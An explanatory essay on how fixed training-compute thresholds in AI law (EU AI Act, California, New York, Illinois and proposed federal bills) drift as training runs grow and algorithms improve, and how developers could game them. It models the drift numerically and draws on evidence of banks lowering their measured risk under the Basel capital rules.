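# How Fixed Numerical Thresholds in AI Regulation Erode and Are Gamed

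## What a numerical threshold does, and which ones AI law uses

A numerical threshold is a number in a rule that imposes duties on firms or products above it but not on those below. Tax codes, bank supervision and vehicle standards all use such thresholds, and since 2023 lawmakers have also used them to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI thresholds are based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. Because models change quickly while the thresholds stay fixed, and developers have some control over the amount counted, a threshold that suited its purpose when legislators wrote it may suit it poorly a few years later.

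A numerical threshold lets developers and regulators determine mostly by calculation which models a law covers. Lawmakers could instead require safety tests for "dangerous" models and let an agency or a court decide which models qualify. But then a developer planning an expensive training run could not know which obligations it would face, and the agency would have to examine every model to decide which ones the law covered. Officials would also have wide discretion, which worries both companies that fear a hostile regulator and citizens who fear one too friendly to industry.

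A numerical threshold makes somewhat arbitrary distinctions between models close to it. Suppose one company trains Model A with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and a competitor trains Model B, of the same design and on the same kind of data, with 1.01 × 10²⁵. Model B took 2 per cent more computation, and tests are unlikely to tell the two apart. But only Model B exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Its maker must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks, while the threshold imposes none of these duties on the maker of Model A. Every threshold produces pairs like these, and a legislature that wants certainty has to accept them. The problem is much more serious if models far below the threshold turn out to be as dangerous as those above it.

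### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Performing 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips never sustain their theoretical speed.

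Before training starts, a developer can estimate the total from two facts about the planned run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), give the standard formula:

C = 6ND

Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and the active ones are those used to process a given token (some designs use only part of the network at a time). Tokens are the fragments, often whole words, into which developers split text. Passing one token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to correct each parameter, takes about twice as many, 4N.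 The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The JRC study gives the same figure and compares it with 4.06 × 10²⁵, which comes from a detailed count that accounts for the very long texts used in part of the training. The two figures differ by about 6 per cent.

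Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of peak, in the middle of the usual range, the chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a normal length for a large run. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it doesn't require knowing the model's design. When analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can give results that differ by up to a factor of two.

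Even the 6 per cent is three times the difference between Model A and Model B. An inspector could not say with confidence which model was above the threshold, so the JRC study suggests allowing a margin of error. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper with the same main title, argued that the exact method is not critical while training runs grow about fourfold a year. That seems right for developers who ignore the threshold, but the last few per cent matter a great deal for a developer aiming to finish just under it.

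### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the early case for compute thresholds when the United States and the EU had already written them into rules but few scholars had discussed them. Those rules address the risk of large-scale harm, which nobody can measure directly in a model that does not yet exist. A regulator therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that risk.

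Compute can serve as a proxy for risk because of scaling laws. As developers put more computation into training, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, and its abilities tend to rise. More able models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. The practical advantages of compute probably mattered as much. A developer can estimate it before training, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of what a model can do, or direct estimates of its risk, would be better proxies. But these are much harder to obtain and would come too late for a rule that has to identify models early.

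Heim and Koessler also claimed that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model, so staying under the threshold also reduces the risk. This holds, in their words, "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but developers are free to change both. Heim and Koessler knew this, but regarded better algorithms as gradual progress in the field rather than circumvention. Either way, models as dangerous as those a legislature wanted to cover may fall below the threshold.

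Compute is also a loose proxy because particular skills can appear suddenly, even though prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes how early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a compute figure is a fair guide to a model's general strength but a poor one to whether it can do some specific dangerous thing. The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubted in 2024 that compute was a good proxy for risk at all, and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They wanted to use compute as a first filter to decide which models a regulator should look at,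 and opposed using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### How a line comes loose from its purpose

Suppose a developer trying to save money finds a training method that reaches the abilities of Model B with half the computation. A model that the legislature meant to cover now falls outside the law. This is drift, in which a fixed threshold fits its purpose less well because the world changes, without anyone trying to avoid the rule. Gaming means changing the measured quantity to get lighter treatment without a matching change in the risk. A developer would be gaming a compute threshold if it stopped the official training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and made up the lost ability through work that the legal definition doesn't count.

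Erosion is the combined effect of drift and gaming. The two can look identical from outside, since both can produce a strong model with a low declared figure, but they need different remedies. A regulator can correct for drift by changing the number. If developers are gaming the threshold, they will aim for the new number as they did for the old one, so the regulator has to change what is counted or add a second test.

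An eroded threshold can cover models the rule was not meant for (over-capture) or miss models it was meant for (under-capture). The same threshold can do both at once, for example by covering an old, harmless model that took a lot of computation to train while missing a newer, more dangerous one that took less.

### The thresholds in AI law

The first compute threshold in force was set in the United States by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, and states then passed their own laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft of June 2026 with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and treats the three state laws as one emerging framework with closely similar definitions of a "frontier model". These laws define the frontier by a fixed number, although the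 word ordinarily refers to the most capable models at a given date or the largest training runs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties and dates in the newer state laws.

Two federal proposals also include numerical thresholds. One is from the AI developer Anthropic, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The other is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains tier by tier in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

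**Compute thresholds in AI law and in two US federal proposals, as of early December 2026**

| Rule | Status | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force since August 2024; duties apply from August 2025 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | A rebuttable presumption of "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
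| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI | July 2025; indicative only | Over 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate text, speech, images or video | The model normally counts as general-purpose. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025; revoked | Over 10²⁶ operations | The company had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) and share the results of adversarial safety tests |
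| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports on new models and incident reports within 15 days; larger developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
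| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations; further duties for large developers | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports; annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 2026; no legal force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending | Published tests and risk reports, independent evaluation and a security programme; government power to block or deter dangerous deployments |
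| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | All developers: transparency and incident reports. Large: a safety framework and a yearly audit. Very large: continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The choice of threshold can change a model's legal status. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is almost four times the EU threshold but well below the American ones. It is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not a "frontier model" under California law.

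The thresholds also differ in legal force. In California, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model by definition, even if its developer can show it is harmless. In the EU, the threshold only shifts the burden of proof. A provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. A badly set threshold should therefore do less damage in the EU, provided that someone contests it.

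Complaints that thresholds cover too many companies have already begun. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a bill written by Anthropic with a computation threshold of 10²⁵, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His post is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Under the published proposal, a start-up below both financial thresholds would have no obligations, however much computation it used. His complaint is therefore valid only if start-ups outgrow those thresholds, or if the bill in circulation was broader than the proposal.

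Federal law may displace some of these thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, could preempt several state laws on AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Trahan had a revised version by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious federal bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

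The EU and U.S. thresholds are also proxies for different things. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines by fixed amounts of harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. Neither purpose is served for long by a fixed number. As training runs grow, the EU's 10²⁵ becomes too low to single out the most advanced models, and as algorithms improve, the American 10²⁶ becomes too high to catch every model that could do harm on that scale.

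## How a fixed compute line drifts as training runs grow and algorithms improve

How far a fixed threshold drifts depends on how fast training runs grow and algorithms improve. Barnett (2025) warns that algorithmic progress may limit what governments can achieve by regulating compute.

Both trends have been roughly exponential, so a simple model is enough to show the effect. Let g be the factor by which the largest training runs grow each year, and let a be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of pre-training compute at 4 to 5 times a year, so 4.5 is a reasonable value for g. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) For a, we start with 3, which is at the low end of the published estimates.

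Suppose a legislature picks a threshold, T₀, that exactly suits its purpose on the day the law passes. Where should the threshold be t years later?

If the legislature was worried about an absolute level of capability, say enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, the threshold should follow the compute needed to reach that skill. The amount shrinks by a factor of a every year:

Constant capability: T₀ / aᵗ

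If the legislature wanted to single out the leading models, whatever they can do, the threshold should remain the same fraction of the largest training run. Call the largest run on the first day F₀, so that the fraction is T₀/F₀. After t years the largest run is F₀ · gᵗ, and the same fraction of it is:

Constant distance from the frontier: (T₀/F₀) × F₀ · gᵗ = T₀ · gᵗ

If both lines start at 10²⁵, then after three years the constant-capability line, which falls threefold a year, is at 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³. The constant-distance line, which rises 4.5-fold a year, has grown by a factor of about 91, to 9.1 × 10²⁶. The two lines are then about 2,500-fold apart.

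The gap between the two lines grows by a factor of g × a each year, here 13.5. This is also the yearly growth in what researchers call effective compute, the number of operations a developer would have needed to match the newest model with the old algorithms. The gap therefore widens as fast as AI improves overall, whether larger training runs or better algorithms contribute more.

Whether an unchanged threshold becomes too high or too low therefore depends on the law's purpose. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is 27 times too high if the legislature cared about a particular capability and 91 times too low if it cared about the leaders. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model in the third year. The model is as strong as one that would have taken 5.4 × 10²⁵ at the start, more than five times the threshold, but the developer has no duties under the law.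 If the law was meant to cover that capability, it has missed this run. Another company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ has all the duties, although its run is about a forty-fifth of the size that the constant-distance line would require. A law meant only for the leaders has wrongly caught this company.

Raising the threshold helps with only one of these errors. At g = 4.5, growth in training runs takes about 18 months to cancel out a tenfold increase, such as the move to 10²⁶ that the JRC study advised for the EU. For a legislature concerned with absolute capability, the same increase weakens the threshold as much as two more years of algorithmic progress would.

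### How fast the compute requirement falls

The value of a is much less certain than the value of g. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates of a from 3 to 60 times a year. The paper considers a stricter rule, an international ban on training runs above a threshold, but the same arithmetic applies. Once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower it. Barnett adds that monitoring limits how far they can usefully do so. A government can watch a few large data centres, but if the compute needed keeps falling, developers will eventually be able to use clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and at the extreme a single consumer graphics chip.

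The table repeats the three-year calculation with faster progress. Its third column gives the number of Nvidia A100 chips needed to finish a run of the resulting size in a week at their theoretical peak speed. A run at the original 10²⁵ operations would need about 53,000 chips.

**What becomes of a 10²⁵ capability after three years, with g = 4.5**

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Compute needed after three years | A100 chips for a one-week run | Gap between the two lines |
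|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | about 2,000 | 2,500-fold |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 13 | 370,000-fold |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | one chip, for 41 hours | 20 million-fold |

The bottom row is hard to believe. It would mean that one rented chip could reproduce in a weekend a model that recently took a large data centre, which is a good reason not to project the highest estimate three years ahead. But even less progress than that would cause trouble for a regulator. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations will take less than 10²³ in a little over four years. The European Commission's guidelines normally begin to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³. At a factor of 16 a year, the same drop takes 20 months.

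The estimates differ by a factor of 20 partly because researchers have measured different things. Barnett's sources for the range include a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues looked at how well language models predicted text over roughly a decade. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. Aaron Scher instead measured catch-up in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, sorting recent models into bands of ability and calculating how quickly the training compute needed to reach each band had fallen. One would expect catch-up to be faster than invention, because later developers have advantages that the first lacked, including the chance to train on a stronger model's answers.

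For a threshold meant to track a fixed capability, catch-up is the more relevant rate. The regulator wants to know when other developers will be able to reach a known dangerous capability with a training run too small for the law to cover, and the danger is the same whether they invent new methods or copy existing ones.

The figure of 60 is also less solid than the post's title suggests. It is a weighted average of the bands on a logarithmic scale, with a mean of 1.76, or about 58 times a year. The median is only 1.21, or 16 times. A few bands with very steep declines evidently pull the average up. When Scher reran the analysis without some of the data points, the mean fell to 44 times while the median stayed at 16. Scher also concedes that leaving out proprietary models with unknown compute may distort the result. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in the same band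 as xAI's Grok 3 and plausibly took less compute than Grok 3. Including it would have lowered that band's starting point and made the decline less steep.

Many algorithmic improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. It might save about 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only on small models would then miss most of the gain it brings at the frontier. As the constant-capability line falls, it moves into smaller runs. If the best new methods lose their advantage in those runs, the fall should slow down, and T₀/aᵗ with a rate measured at the frontier will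 exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up.

Using a single value of a is a simplification. The compute needed for good programming may fall much faster than the compute needed for expertise in virology, and a law on catastrophic risk has to cover both.

Some developers have begun to discuss a measure that already reflects algorithmic gains. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models, their error in predicting text, and proposed that laboratories agree on a common limit to it until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this proposal and Anthropic's decision two weeks later to publish its own loss curves. If a better algorithm brings a model to the same loss with half the compute, a limit on loss still applies. The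 limit would not account for abilities that developers add after pre-training.

### How many models cross a fixed line

The main effect of growing training runs on a regulator with a fixed budget is that it has more models to supervise. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, work done at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models there will be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute that developers will use for training, divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of past years, and counted the models above each threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, the results are ranges.

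"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Above 10²⁶, the threshold in the American laws, it forecasts 45 to 148, with a median of 81. In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ and 2 above 10²⁶. On the median forecast, the EU count grows more than fivefold in under four years and the American count about fortyfold. The American count grows faster because few training runs had passed 10²⁶ by 2025.

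These totals count models rather than companies, and they somewhat overstate the work involved. One developer may account for a dozen entries that share most of their paperwork, and a model from 2024 stays in a running total even if its maker has since withdrawn it. The forecast also depends on developers continuing to divide their compute as they did in the past. A company that puts more of its chips into serving customers, or into one enormous run instead of several large ones, will add fewer models to the list. Extrapolating from years without binding thresholds also cannot show how many developers will aim to finish just below one.

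Training compute could grow faster or slower than the 4 to 5 times a year that Kumar and Manning report. Epoch AI points to reasoning training, a later stage in which a model practises working through problems step by step. Developers had been increasing the compute for this stage tenfold every three to five months, from a low base. For the strongest version of o1, reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. At that rate of growth, it would use as much compute as pre-training within about half a year, doubling the total and pushing some models over a threshold early. After that, the pace cannot last because both stages need the same chips.

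Evidence in the other direction came in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models use. 机器之心 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the announcement, the figure includes training after pre-training.

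At g = 4.5, about as many models should exceed 10²⁶ as exceeded 10²⁵ a year and a half earlier, which implies roughly 30 models above the American threshold by the autumn of 2026. If most of the recent models from one leading developer are still below it, the true number may be much smaller, although other companies may use more compute for the same result. Most developers do not publish their training compute, so any count of models above a threshold relies heavily on outside estimates, and McCandlish's remark suggests that those estimates have been too high for at least one large company.

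No known model had reached the American laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations when President Biden's order introduced it in October 2023. With a = 3, a capability that would have taken 10²⁶ operations then takes about 3 × 10²⁴ at the end of 2026. A model can therefore be well under the threshold and well beyond the capability the threshold once implied, as some of the strongest models on the market appear to be. These models are not "frontier models" under California law unless the legal count includes compute that McCandlish's figure leaves out.

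Anthropic probably still crosses the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, notes that "most" allows for the company's largest models having used more, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶. Nesov also guesses that training improvements in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given strength by a factor of 3, so Anthropic could now build an equally strong model with 10²⁶. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the margin is small. Another year of progress at that rate would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵. A developer could then release a model as strong as Fable 5.0 without crossing any American threshold now in law, although the EU's would still apply.

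### The dispute over 10²⁵

The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, is fundamentally about which of the two lines a law should follow. In an October post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", as reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., David Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models, which the article puts at roughly 10²⁷. Sacks argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers, while well-funded laboratories could absorb them and gain an advantage.

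Sacks's factor of 100 matches what the drift model predicts for a threshold that sat at the frontier three years ago, but it is less clear whether it describes the frontier of late 2026. A few days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish said that models that had advanced the frontier were at less than ten times the proposed threshold. If Nesov's guess about Fable 5.0 is right, that model is at 30 times the threshold. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big run, due to start in January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 150 times the threshold. Sacks's number therefore seems about right for the largest runs that companies are now preparing, but too large for many of the best models already on sale.

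His point about small firms depends on whether the draft bill kept the financial tests in Anthropic's published proposal. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the draft as putting that proposal's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that it did. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

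Even if the gap really is a factor of 100, it does not follow that 10²⁵ is too low. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is no less useful to that novice because another company has since trained a model 100 times larger. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) takes this absolute view. It bases the scope of its proposal on what Anthropic currently believes it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and it borrows its definition of catastrophic risk from California law, which counts deaths and damage without reference to the state of the art. The framework also accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, which on this view is a reason to lower the threshold, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

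This reply shows that a danger doesn't shrink as the frontier moves, but not that the danger begins at 10²⁵. Someone could believe in absolute thresholds and still agree with Sacks that today's is too low. If serious danger first appeared at around 3 × 10²⁶, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover many harmless models now. At a = 3, the compute needed for the dangerous capability would fall to 10²⁵ in about three years, after which the threshold would be too high.

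A better defence of Sacks's position is that society adapts to new capabilities. Software companies repair the flaws that a given model can find, often with the help of a stronger one. Health agencies can stockpile protective equipment and build systems to detect new pathogens. A capability that would be catastrophic in 2026 might be only troublesome in 2029, and a law that still policed it would waste effort. Anthropic's framework covers such measures in its second half, but warns that the most important ones "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis".

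One more factor brings this argument into the model. Let s be the factor by which the capability that society can safely withstand grows each year, measured in effective compute. The right threshold after t years is then:

With adaptation: T₀ · (s/a)ᵗ

If society doesn't adapt at all, s is 1 and the formula gives the constant-capability line. For the threshold to keep its distance from the frontier, as Sacks would like, s has to equal g × a, or 13.5, which means society's defences would have to improve as fast as AI as a whole. Even keeping the threshold fixed requires s to equal a, so defences would have to improve threefold each year, or sixteenfold if catch-up is as fast as Scher's median.

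Nobody has a good estimate of s, and it surely differs from one danger to another. A software company can release a patch within days of learning about a flaw, while a national system for detecting pathogens takes years to fund and build. A single compute threshold for both risks could therefore become too low for cyberattacks while it is already too high for biological weapons.

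## How banks lowered their measured risk under the Basel rules

Gaming is harder to prove than drift, because a firm can usually offer an innocent reason for what it did. AI thresholds are too new to have left much evidence either way, but bank capital rules have a far longer record. Regulators have held banks to an international numerical minimum since 1988, and since 2007 they have let many large banks use their own estimates of risk in the calculation. Economists have compared those estimates with what happened to the borrowers.

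### The capital ratio

A bank borrows most of the money it lends, largely from depositors. The rest is capital, which belongs to its shareholders. When loans go bad, the shareholders lose first. A bank with loans of 100, deposits of 92 and capital of 8 can lose up to 8 and still repay its depositors in full.

How much capital is enough depends on how risky the loans are. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on standards that each country then writes into its own law, therefore tied its minimum to risk-weighted assets:

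Capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a percentage, called the risk weight, and adding up the results. A loan of 100 with a weight of 100 per cent counts as 100, so the bank needs 8 of capital for it. With a weight of 35 per cent, the same loan counts as 35, and the bank needs only 2.8.

A bank can therefore raise its capital ratio without raising any money. Suppose it has capital of 8 and a single loan of 100 with a risk weight of 100 per cent, which puts it at the 8 per cent minimum. If the weight falls to 80 per cent, the ratio rises to 10 per cent. The rule is meant to work this way if the borrower has become safer. But if only the estimate has changed, the bank can lose as much as before and has the same 8 to cover it. The threshold here is 8 per cent, and the bank can game its risk-weighted assets,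 which are a proxy for the losses it might suffer.

Banks have a reason to lower their measured risk, because they generally regard capital as more expensive than borrowed money. Interest payments reduce a bank's tax bill, and government guarantees make depositors willing to accept low interest rates. Some economists dispute that holding more capital would cost banks much, but Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche, whose study of risk weights appears below, take banks' lobbying for lower requirements as a sign that banks at least believe it would.

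### Basel I put the same price on unlike loans

The first Basel accord, of 1988, had only a handful of risk weights. Cash was weighted at zero, claims on banks in rich countries at 20 per cent, home mortgages at 50 per cent, and ordinary lending to companies and consumers at 100 per cent. A bank therefore needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan of the same size to a struggling property developer.

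Suppose the manufacturer's loan earns the bank 0.8 a year on each 100 lent, after funding costs and expected losses, and the developer's loan earns 2. The bank must hold capital of 8 against each loan, so the first returns 10 per cent on capital and the second 25 per cent. If the rule had required 4 against the safe loan and 20 against the risky one, the returns would have been 20 and 10 per cent, and the bank would have preferred the manufacturer. The flat weight rewarded banks for picking the riskiest borrowers in each category. Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016) acknowledges this, although it is a defence of internal models commissioned by a banking trade association.

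The same rule made safer loans expensive to keep, so banks moved many of them off their books through securitisation, in which a bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company that pays for them by selling bonds to investors. For example, a bank needs capital of 8 to hold a pool of 100 in consumer loans, even if losses above 3 are very unlikely. If it sells the pool but agrees to bear the first 3 of any losses, it can lose at most 3, so it needs no more capital than that. Its requirement has fallen by more than half, but it still bears nearly all the likely losses. The loans that remain on its books are, on average, riskier than before.

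The weights also influenced what banks and other investors bought. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) cites the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low weights on mortgage-backed securities drew in so much money that the securities became a danger to the whole financial system. If he is right, the low weights helped create risk as well as misstating it.

Finer categories would not have removed the incentive, since every category contains some loans riskier than others. Santos and a coauthor (2018) studied banks under rules that rely on credit ratings, which sort borrowers more finely than Basel I did. Banks with less capital chose syndicated loans (loans that several banks make jointly) that paid more interest and had a higher "debt beta", meaning the loans lose more value when the whole economy does badly. Ratings capture little of that risk, although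 it is the kind most likely to hurt many banks at once.

### From an estimate to a risk weight under Basel II

The Committee published its second accord in 2004 to tie capital requirements more closely to the risk of each loan. Banks could stay with a standard approach, which kept fixed weights for most companies, or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which the bank estimated the inputs and the Committee's formula converted them into a weight.

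The main input to the formula is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. For a company, the bank usually estimates this by fitting a statistical model to past defaults, using figures from company accounts such as debt, profit and sales growth. The median estimate in the German data that Behn and colleagues studied was 0.38 per cent. The formula also needs the loss given default, which is the share of the loan that the bank would fail to recover. In the foundation version of the approach, the rules set this figure, which is 45 per cent for an ordinary unsecured loan. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates the loss given default, the amount outstanding at default and the loan's maturity.

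The formula first converts the default probability for an average year into the default rate for an exceptionally bad one, of a kind that should come once in a thousand years. For 0.38 per cent, the result is about 8.3 per cent. Banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses out of income, so the formula subtracts the ordinary default rate before multiplying by the loss given default:

0.45 × (8.3% − 0.38%) ≈ 3.6% of the loan

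Adjustments for maturity (here two and a half years) and for the overall level of requirements raise this to about 5.2 per cent, the capital the bank needs. Dividing by 8 per cent gives a risk weight of 65 per cent.

The risk weight rises steeply with the estimated probability of default for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. If the bank had estimated the probability at 0.54 per cent, the weight would have been 76 per cent. The same increase of 0.16 of a percentage point would raise the weight far less for a borrower whose estimate was already 5 per cent.

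A bank cannot change the formula, and it needs its supervisor's permission to change a model, but it has considerable freedom over what goes into the model. It chooses which past years of data to use, how to adjust for booms and recessions, and what to assume about types of borrower that have rarely defaulted. Models can include judgements about the quality of a company's managers or its competitive position, and a loan officer may or may not record worrying news about a borrower. Loan officers can also override the model's result, although a supervisor may demand a new model if they do so too often. In the advanced version, the bank also makes choices about recoveries, for which it has data only from loans that defaulted.

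German banks had to show supervisors that they had used a model internally for at least three years before using it to calculate capital requirements, and they had to validate it every year afterwards. But at many banks, supervisors had to examine more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Like AI developers who test their own models, banks produce the risk estimates themselves and gain when those estimates are low.

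### What happened when supervisors approved the models

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. All of them received approval between 2007 and 2010 to use internal ratings, so the paper could compare each bank's average risk weight, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets, before and after approval. The comparison allowed for the bank's size, its lending, national economic growth and the year.

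After approval, the average risk weight fell from 51.5 to 48.6 per cent. This raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 per cent without any new capital. That gain of 0.64 percentage points was sizeable compared with the changes of about two points that regulators were arguing over as they negotiated the next accord, Basel III.

The fall alone does not show that anyone did anything wrong. The Committee had deliberately set slightly lower capital requirements for banks that used internal ratings, to compensate them for the expense of building the rating systems. Mariathasan and Merrouche distinguish four possible reasons for the rest of the fall. Banks may have moved their money into assets with lower weights, or better measurement may have shown that the old weights were too high. Their models may have contained honest mistakes. Or the banks may have chosen assumptions that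 reduced the capital they needed, which is the only one of the four that counts as gaming.

### A changed mix of loans

Mariathasan and Merrouche tested the first explanation, a changed mix of loans, by controlling for each bank's corporate loans, home loans and liquid assets. Few banks published such detail, so the sample shrank to 148 yearly observations, and the effect of approval was no longer statistically significant. It returned when they stopped controlling for differences between years, but leaving out that control makes the evidence weak for a period that includes a financial crisis. The effect survived the extra controls among weakly capitalised banks, but they defined that group to include every bank up to one standard deviation above the average, which is most banks. The result also held with stricter definitions, but only without the detailed loan categories. From these data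 alone, a changed mix of loans could still explain a good part of the fall.

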